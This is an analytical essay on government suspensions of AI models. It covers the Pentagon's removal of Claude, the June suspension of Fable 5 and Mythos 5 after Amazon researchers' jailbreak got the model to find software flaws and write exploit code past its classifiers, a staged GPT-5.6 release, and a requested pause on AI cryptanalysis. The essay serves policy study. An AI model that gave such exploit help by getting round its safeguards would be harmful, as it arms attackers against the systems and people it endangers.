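It is hard to tell whether the military is worse off. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. That isn't a fair comparison of the models, because the official blamed the military platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect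 the models to their email.

Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. If a second model had already been approved and in use, the Pentagon could probably have stopped using Claude within weeks.

### What the courts did

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on March 9, and the results conflict.

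In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders on March 26 but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Davies' second memo came a week later and no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The timing suggests that the Pentagon had begun treating the removal as an ordinary choice of supplier, at least formally.

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found the sabotage theory baseless. No one disputed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. By then the government had narrowed its worry to the possibility that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

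The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined on April 8 to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. The majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

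The two rulings differ partly over how much proof a government needs before it acts on a suspicion about a supplier. Lin wanted evidence of a specific risk, while the Washington majority accepted that the model was unpredictable and that the Pentagon did not trust the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the majority's judges called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description applies to every large model, including the ones that replaced Claude.

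On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The case was still open in mid-November.

As of December 2026, the Pentagon has stopped using Claude, and one of the two designations stands. Civilian agencies may use Claude again. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA was offering them Claude for $1 per user in the autumn, under a deal that Anthropic extended to October 31.

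### Immediate stop or phase-out

A phase-out protects people who depend on a system, at the price of leaving a system that someone has judged unacceptable in use for months. The test from the first section can handle this if it includes time. Let h be the average harm per day from leaving the system on, and C(t) the harm done by removing it after t days' notice. An immediate stop costs C(0). A phase-out lasting T days costs hT + C(T), so it is the better choice when

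hT < C(0) − C(T).

Suppose, again for illustration, that removing a model overnight would do 50 units of harm, but only 10 after a month's preparation and 5 after six months. The six-month phase-out is better than the overnight stop if h is below 0.25 units a day. But the one-month phase-out is better than the six-month one once h exceeds about 0.03, because the last five months of preparation prevent only 5 units of harm. Long phase-outs make sense only when the daily risk is very low or preparation takes that long.

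This counts against giving every system the same deadline. A unit that used Claude to summarise documents could have stopped using it within a week or two, but Maven could not have done so in wartime. A single deadline allows that unit to wait until Maven is ready.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is about the same every day and that announcing the phase-out doesn't change it. This was roughly true of Claude if Lin's account is right, because a model that its maker can't reach does not become more dangerous between March and September. If the worry was a poisoned update, the Pentagon could have refused updates and kept the version it had already tested, though that version would have fallen behind newer models. The statute required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon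 had considered.

If Anthropic had been a saboteur, giving it six months' notice would have been a serious mistake. The government would have publicly denounced a hostile supplier, threatened it with criminal consequences and then gone on using its product to help choose targets. Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon had similarly contradicted itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding contractors to use it.

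Officials may have believed their own warning despite this contradiction, because removing Claude overnight during a war might have been worse than a real but small risk of sabotage. Their other conduct gave Lin better evidence that they did not believe it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports she cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

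A phase-out is much harder to defend when the system is doing harm. If the Pentagon had discovered that Claude was misidentifying targets, keeping it in Maven for six more months would have been intolerable, and analysts would have had to return to slower methods at once. Similar errors might have been tolerable for a while in an office that used Claude to draft memos and checked every one.

The transition period protected the military from losing a tool, but it exposed people in Iran, who had no say in the timetable, to any mistakes Claude might make in targeting. The bias that makes developers halt AI systems too rarely also tends to make withdrawal deadlines too long.

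Finally, a phase-out needs a rule for what happens if the replacement isn't ready on the last day. Davies' rule was that Claude had to be removed anyway unless she personally agreed otherwise. That is a reasonable default, but it is less convincing because she had already moved the last day by almost four weeks.

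## The worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude. On June 12, 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer in less than five hours.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has few safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use such models to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic used classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, to screen its conversations. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over when a request concerned a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity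 or biology (Uren, 2026, *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*).

### From the jailbreak to the return

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else.

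Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

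Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to the models, wherever that person was. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

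The government may have wanted to block Americans too. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, argues in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that this was officials' real goal, and that they used export controls as a legal tool to achieve it.

The restriction applied "until further notice", so the models would stay off by default. Within two weeks of restricting ChatGPT, Italy's Garante had published its conditions for the service's return and a deadline for meeting them. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, set no end date, and Anthropic's staff negotiated with officials every day.

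On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His second letter did not mention Fable 5. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records. Anthropic was still working with the government on restoring Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

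In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for this and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's first letter cited laws on exporting civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

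Officials instead gave their reasons to reporters, mostly anonymously. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable 5 anyway. The White House also said that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to a foreign company with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that this company, a global telecoms firm, had lost its access without any threat of export controls. Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first response to Amazon's report was that this was "not a real issue", but the source close to Anthropic denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the matter.

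Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, does such evaluations (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because this type of letter does not require their review.

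According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested the original safeguards and their replacement and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards might still be inadequate for a sufficiently dangerous model. But the order would be easier to judge if the government had published the evaluation behind it.

Anthropic replied on June 12 that the government had described one narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. The company and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so a general rule of recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. It had planned to catch successful attacks through monitoring, and kept customers'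 data for 30 days to do so. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic's main evidence came from testing whether other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Many less capable models could find the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried produced the same demonstration. It tried at least eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from the company's least capable line.

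This affects R, the residual loss in the test p(L − R) > C. If an attacker who loses Fable 5 can get the same answer from GPT-5.5, L − R is close to zero, and the stop fails the test even when C is small, however likely the alarm is to be correct.

The comparison comes from the company under the order, which chose the models, ran the tests and was preparing to sell its shares to the public. The comparison has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of question that defenders normally ask. However, she was shown the report by Anthropic.

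Even if the comparison is accurate, it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The officials worried about what else someone might get out of Fable 5. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they had not passed the bar Mythos set. If the jailbreak was a first step towards a universal one, R was much lower, since other public models could not do everything Mythos 5 could.

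The decision therefore depended on the chance that the narrow jailbreak would lead to a wide one. Suppose a wide jailbreak would do 1,000 units of harm, people could do 300 of those with other models, and withdrawing Fable 5 would do 5 units. Withdrawing it is then worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.7% (5 divided by 700). On June 12 it would have been hard for anyone outside Anthropic to tell whether the chance was that high.

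### The argument for stopping first

Uren gives the best reason for a stop. Anthropic's whole release strategy relied on the safeguards, because the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same model underneath. Anyone with a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would in effect have had Mythos 5, and Anthropic had said somebody would probably find one eventually. Uren thinks the company should have agreed when officials asked it to reassess its safeguards. He also thinks a formal assessment would be a better basis for such decisions than phone calls from Amazon's chief executive.

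A short stop seems defensible. Amazon's finding was new, and Anthropic was judging its own product. Anthropic had checked the jailbreak and found it minor, but a company that was fooling itself would have reached the same conclusion, and officials had no independent way to tell the difference on a Friday afternoon.

But this argument justifies a suspension only while someone is examining the jailbreak. Testing a handful of known flaws on about eight models probably takes days, and CAISI could have repeated the work over a weekend with Anthropic's help. If it had got the same results, something worse would have seemed less likely, and the case for keeping Fable 5 offline would have been weaker. Fable 5 was offline for two and a half weeks. Some of that time went into training a better classifier, and some into negotiating commitments about future models, which had little to do with whether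 this jailbreak was dangerous.

The argument also applies poorly to Mythos 5, because a jailbreak removes safeguards and the Glasswing partners already had a version with few of them. Amazon's report was not grounds for restricting Mythos 5, though the government may have had other grounds, such as its worry about the telecoms company.

Anthropic might have got a better outcome by voluntarily pausing Fable 5. A pause of a few days could have let partners keep Mythos 5 and allowed Anthropic to set the end date. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to "fix or pause access", though officials might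 still have asked for more.

### The security professionals' open letter

On Sunday, June 14, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published a letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that more than 40 people had signed by that evening, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported more than a hundred signatories by June 16.

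The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they called the order a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders. They reasoned that attackers would carry on with other tools, including Chinese models that anyone can download, while law-abiding security teams lost theirs.

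The signatories also wrote that GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models could do what had alarmed the government, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If those models are good enough for attackers, defenders can use them too, and the suspension made little difference to either side. But if Fable 5 was much better than the alternatives, an attacker who got past its safeguards would have gained from it.

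The argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Vetted defenders could use all of Mythos 5's abilities, but attackers had to get past safeguards to use any of them. Stamos told Axios that the demonstrations that worried officials could become fully autonomous attacks only with Mythos 5 or an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Withdrawing Mythos 5 from the partners therefore took away an advantage that defenders had over most attackers.

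Defenders who used Fable 5 probably lost less. Its safeguards were so strict that, according to the letter, security professionals were joking about them on launch day. Opus 4.8 often answered their security questions instead, and it never went offline. Defenders had also had access to Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it.

Some Glasswing partners could also fall back on Mythos Preview, since Anthropic understood the order to cover only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Several companies told Bloomberg that they could still use the preview model, and heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that Cisco and the security consultancy Dragos confirmed this publicly. Other partners, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lost access.

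Mythos Preview was useful to keep. Mozilla's Firefox team had used it to find 271 vulnerabilities, which the team fixed in a single version of the browser. But Mozilla had also found 22 security-sensitive bugs with Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial model, so defenders without any version of Mythos could still use other models to find bugs.

Nobody seems to have documented any harm from the suspension, such as a delayed fix, a halted project or a break-in that Mythos 5 would have prevented. The evidence from the time consists of predictions. For example, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction "can hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a lawsuit to overturn the order by a customer with employees in Canada, but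 the customer argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers.

The lack of evidence doesn't prove there was no harm. Companies rarely announce that they were slow to fix a flaw, and a two-week delay to one security team's work would not show up in any public statistic. Software makers as a whole issued patches at record rates over the following months, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Any slowdown was therefore small or brief. The signatories were probably right that withdrawing Mythos 5 from its partners hurt defenders more than attackers, but they overstated the same argument about Fable 5.

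### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

The wave of attacks that security professionals had expected arrived in the autumn. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. Developers had built these frameworks for authorised security testing. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent one, Artex, against the European Commission in October. They ran the frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

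None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency concluded that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An agent can find a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection within minutes, but the owner can remove it first.

This evidence weakens both sides' arguments about the June suspension. If attackers can manage with cheap open models, withdrawing Fable 5 would have done little to stop them, so the residual loss was high. But if basic precautions prevent nearly all of these attacks, most organisations did not need Mythos 5 to protect themselves. The exceptions are organisations like Mozilla, whose software other people depend on. Installing their fixes is one of those basic precautions, and the fixes can't be written until someone finds the flaws.

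The finding has limits. The NCSC can only describe attacks it knows about, and it noted that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, which may not last. Attacks in November with ordinary models also don't show what attackers could have done in June with a fully jailbroken Fable 5. The NCSC has since become more worried. In December it warned in a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

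### What a narrower stop would have needed

The letter restricted only foreign nationals, but it led to a suspension for everyone. To keep serving other users, Anthropic would have had to establish each user's citizenship. Knowing where users were would not have been enough, since the order covered even a Canadian living in Texas. Many people also reach a model through an employer's account or another company's product, so those firms would have had to check their own staff and customers. None of these checks could have been done in an evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they now needed controls of this kind.

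Nationality checks would also have been a poor safeguard, because the danger depended on what a user asked and whether the classifiers caught it. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a European bank's security team could not. Swire points out that US banks deal with European ones, so leaving foreign defenders with weaker tools can harm Americans.

Vetted access was more practical, and it is how Mythos 5 returned on June 26. It requires a list of approved users and someone with the authority to decide who is on it. Anthropic already had a list of Glasswing partners, but the dispute over the telecoms company had made officials doubt its vetting, and drawing up a new list took two weeks. Critics said the government's choices were opaque. "No one knows how these companies are picked", John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression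 told reporters, according to Hiru News. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on a list and its criteria before the release, Mythos 5 might have stayed online for the partners on that list.

The narrowest option was to send more requests to Opus 4.8. The system for this already existed, and users would have got a weaker answer instead of none. But Fable 5's classifiers had to recognise a request as risky before passing it on, and Amazon's researchers had found a way to get past them. Anthropic could have used a cruder rule for a few days, such as sending every request that involved computer code to Opus 4.8. Programmers would have temporarily lost the new model, but people could still have used it to write or translate. However, this would not have satisfied an order based on nationality. The government could have requested such a rule only if it had been willing to discuss how the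 model worked before deciding what to do.

### The new classifier

Anthropic eventually made a narrow fix of this type by training a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not published how many. If it wrongly flagged one extra request in every 200, a programmer who sends 100 requests a day would get the weaker model one extra time every two days, which is far less disruptive than losing Fable 5 altogether. However, the suspension ended after two and a half weeks, while the false alarms will continue until Anthropic improves the classifier.

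Whose work the new classifier mostly blocks depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only those requests. It says that Amazon's technique reached only this margin and produced routine defensive work. If so, the new classifier mostly blocks routine defensive work, and the signatories' complaint applies to it as well as to the suspension.

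### A scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic disagreed partly because they had no common way of describing how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
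- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

Capability gain is close to L − R, because a jailbreak scores low if weaker models can already do the same. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison is right, but it might score quite high on ease, since Anthropic's officials told the government that it was relatively simple. Anthropic's June 30 outline did not include a method for combining the four scores, so a dispute like the one in June could easily recur over how to weight them. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would be used to rate, so a regulator would probably want its own scorers.

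Under the proposal, the model still keeps running by default until someone confirms that a jailbreak is severe. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". This default is reasonable for minor jailbreaks, which will be common. For a potentially severe one, it might be better to restrict the affected feature after a set number of hours unless someone has shown that the jailbreak is minor.

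### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the government tried a different approach with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration wanted to give US intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments got access.

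OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on June 26. It publicly objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on July 9, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

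The thirteen-day delay to GPT-5.6's public launch was almost as long as Fable 5's absence, but it did less damage. Customers could not yet have built anything on the model, and they kept the models they already had. The government also examined it before hostile users could reach it. A restriction before release will therefore usually have a lower C than a withdrawal, and the advantage grows with the time people would otherwise have spent coming to rely on the model.

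It is less clear how voluntary the arrangement was. A White House official told Axios that companies need no permission to release a model, and that an executive order of June 2 rules out mandatory licensing. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had effectively taken Fable 5 off the market, which OpenAI could hardly have ignored. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. The government had also published no deadline for its review, so a stalled review could have kept the model from the public for much longer.

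GPT-5.6 also made it less useful to keep Fable 5 offline. OpenAI reported that the strongest version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. Sol had its own safeguards, so its release did not give everyone those abilities, but it did give attackers another powerful public model to try to jailbreak. If the government had kept Fable 5 off the market into the autumn, the suspension would have prevented less and less harm as rival models improved, while continuing to hurt Anthropic's customers.

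## The request to pause AI cryptography research

In June 2026 the US government took a model away from people who were already using it. That autumn the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause internal research in which their models look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects online payments, private messages and software updates. Unlike the June action, this pause would take nothing away from customers on the day it began. But cryptography that is already weak stays weak whether or not anyone studies it, so pausing the research would not by itself make the world safe.

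### What the NSA reportedly asked for

The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, first reported the request on December 3. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency.

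VandeHei (2026) gives a similar account in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked the labs to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

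The NSA has since disputed these reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and wanted any such work kept "need-to-know". He gave the instruction in mid-November, so it may have been a response to the NSA, but nobody has reported a connection.

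### What the companies said they would do

On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said that they:

- had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models;
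- would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries;
- were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography;
- would move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

They defended pre-release testing of their models' cryptographic abilities as good practice, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They did not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause. Their response sounds like a polite refusal to stop the work entirely, though it is compatible with the small, supervised team the NSA reportedly wanted.

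Outsiders still can't tell how serious the discoveries are. The companies didn't name an algorithm. Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that RSA-2048, which protects websites and online banking, was not compromised, Faisal reports. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, advised people to assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families of public-key cryptography (post quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

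The official warnings of December 2 were also confusing. The NSA and two other federal bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the NSA alone called them part of "a significant threat". Both descriptions could be accurate if the danger is a few years away, and experts responded roughly that way. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but told businesses to change algorithms quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

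### Why the same finding helps attackers and defenders

Most cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Mathematicians usually can't prove that such a problem is hard, so people trust an algorithm because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Someone who finds a weakness can exploit it, but defenders have no reason to replace the algorithm until they know about the weakness. The outcome depends on who learns of it first and how long the replacement takes.

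Replacing an algorithm is much slower than fixing an ordinary software bug, because both ends of a connection have to support the new one and some of the old ones are built into hardware. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment people are buying today may be impossible to secure. The replacements already exist because governments have long worried that quantum computers would break the older algorithms. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the US standards agency, NIST, published the first "post-quantum" standards in 2024 and that governments' deadlines for adopting them run to 2035.

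The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Replacing the algorithm does not protect messages that someone has already copied. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, are less exposed because a forged signature is mostly useless once everyone has stopped accepting the old scheme.

### HAWK

HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum signature standard, had survived two years of expert review at NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours. The model usage cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

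The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, and longer keys would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

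Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

If Anthropic had not looked, other reviewers might still have caught the flaw before NIST made its choice, as researchers did with SIKE, an earlier candidate they broke in an hour on a laptop. But if everyone had missed it, HAWK could have become a standard, and finding the flaw a few years later would have set off another slow replacement.

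HAWK also shows how cheap this kind of discovery has become. A criminal gang or a government could afford $100,000, but either would also need a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that Mythos Preview's faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, was correct. The model's attack on HAWK was easy to verify because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys, as the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Under strict secrecy, fewer people can check results, and a mistaken one could lead a government to order an expensive, unnecessary replacement.

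### Stop looking, restrict the findings or disclose in stages

A lab that suspects its models can break important cryptography could stop looking for flaws, which is close to what Chen reportedly instructed. The lab can't leak a discovery it never makes, but someone else could still find the flaw.

It could also keep looking and restrict the findings, as the two companies say they are doing. This would warn defenders without giving attackers a method, but it relies heavily on the labs' security. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) also objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Even if the details stay secret, once the public knows that AI has found a weakness somewhere in current cryptography, every rival lab and intelligence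 agency has a better reason to search for it.

Staged disclosure means telling more people as each group becomes able to act. With HAWK, the main stages were telling the designers in June and everyone else in July, though Anthropic also gave government and industry partners advance copies. With the discoveries announced in December, the labs told the government first, Cloudflare and perhaps others got a briefing, and then the public got a warning without the details. Outside cryptographers are still waiting for the methods, and nobody has said when or whether they will get them. If the people in charge can't agree on the next stage, secrecy continues by default, so it would help to agree in advance on a date or condition for publishing.

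### Goldwasser's argument and the case for a pause

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the need for care in disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography is strong because of decades of open research and determined attempts to break it. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in maintaining public confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

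The timing also supports her. Organisations are partway through moving to post-quantum algorithms, and Green wrote in July that "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", or codebreaking (quoted in Willison, 2026). A flaw in a new standard does least damage if someone finds it before the standard is adopted worldwide. On November 30 Anthropic published theoretical work on a quantum attack against the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Goldwasser says this attack would need astronomically powerful quantum computers to threaten deployed systems. But a blanket pause would have stopped this research too, and people would have hurried onto algorithms that AI had barely tested.

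The best argument for a pause is that AI has greatly sped up finding flaws but not replacing algorithms. When human experts needed years to find a weakness, the world had some chance of keeping up. A lab that can now find one in a week may have to guard it for most of a decade against spies, careless employees and perhaps its own models. Goldwasser's examples of healthy scrutiny don't fully answer this, because openly trying to break a candidate like HAWK is quite different from doing the same to an algorithm that banks are using. If a secret flaw is stolen, the lab can't undo the theft, whereas it could resume paused research later.

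### When a pause is safer

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a system in use has a flaw, and let:

- a be the chance per year that an attacker finds it independently;
- s be the extra chance per year that an attacker gets it because the labs looked, through theft or a helpful hint;
- N be the number of years until the system is replaced if defenders don't learn of the flaw;
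- W be the number of years if they do.

If the labs pause, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw in time to use it is about aN, as long as a is small. Such an attacker has N/2 years on average before the system disappears. The expected exposure is therefore about aN²/2 years. If the labs look, it is (a + s)W²/2. Looking is safer when

(a + s)W² < aN².

W is zero for an undeployed scheme like HAWK, because its designers can withdraw it before anyone relies on it. Looking is then better even if a leak is likely. The table gives invented figures for a system that would otherwise stay in use for nine years, until 2035.

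| Situation | a | s | W | Exposure if labs pause | Exposure if labs look | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning speeds up replacement a lot | 2% | 2% | 5 years | 0.81 years | 0.50 years | Look |
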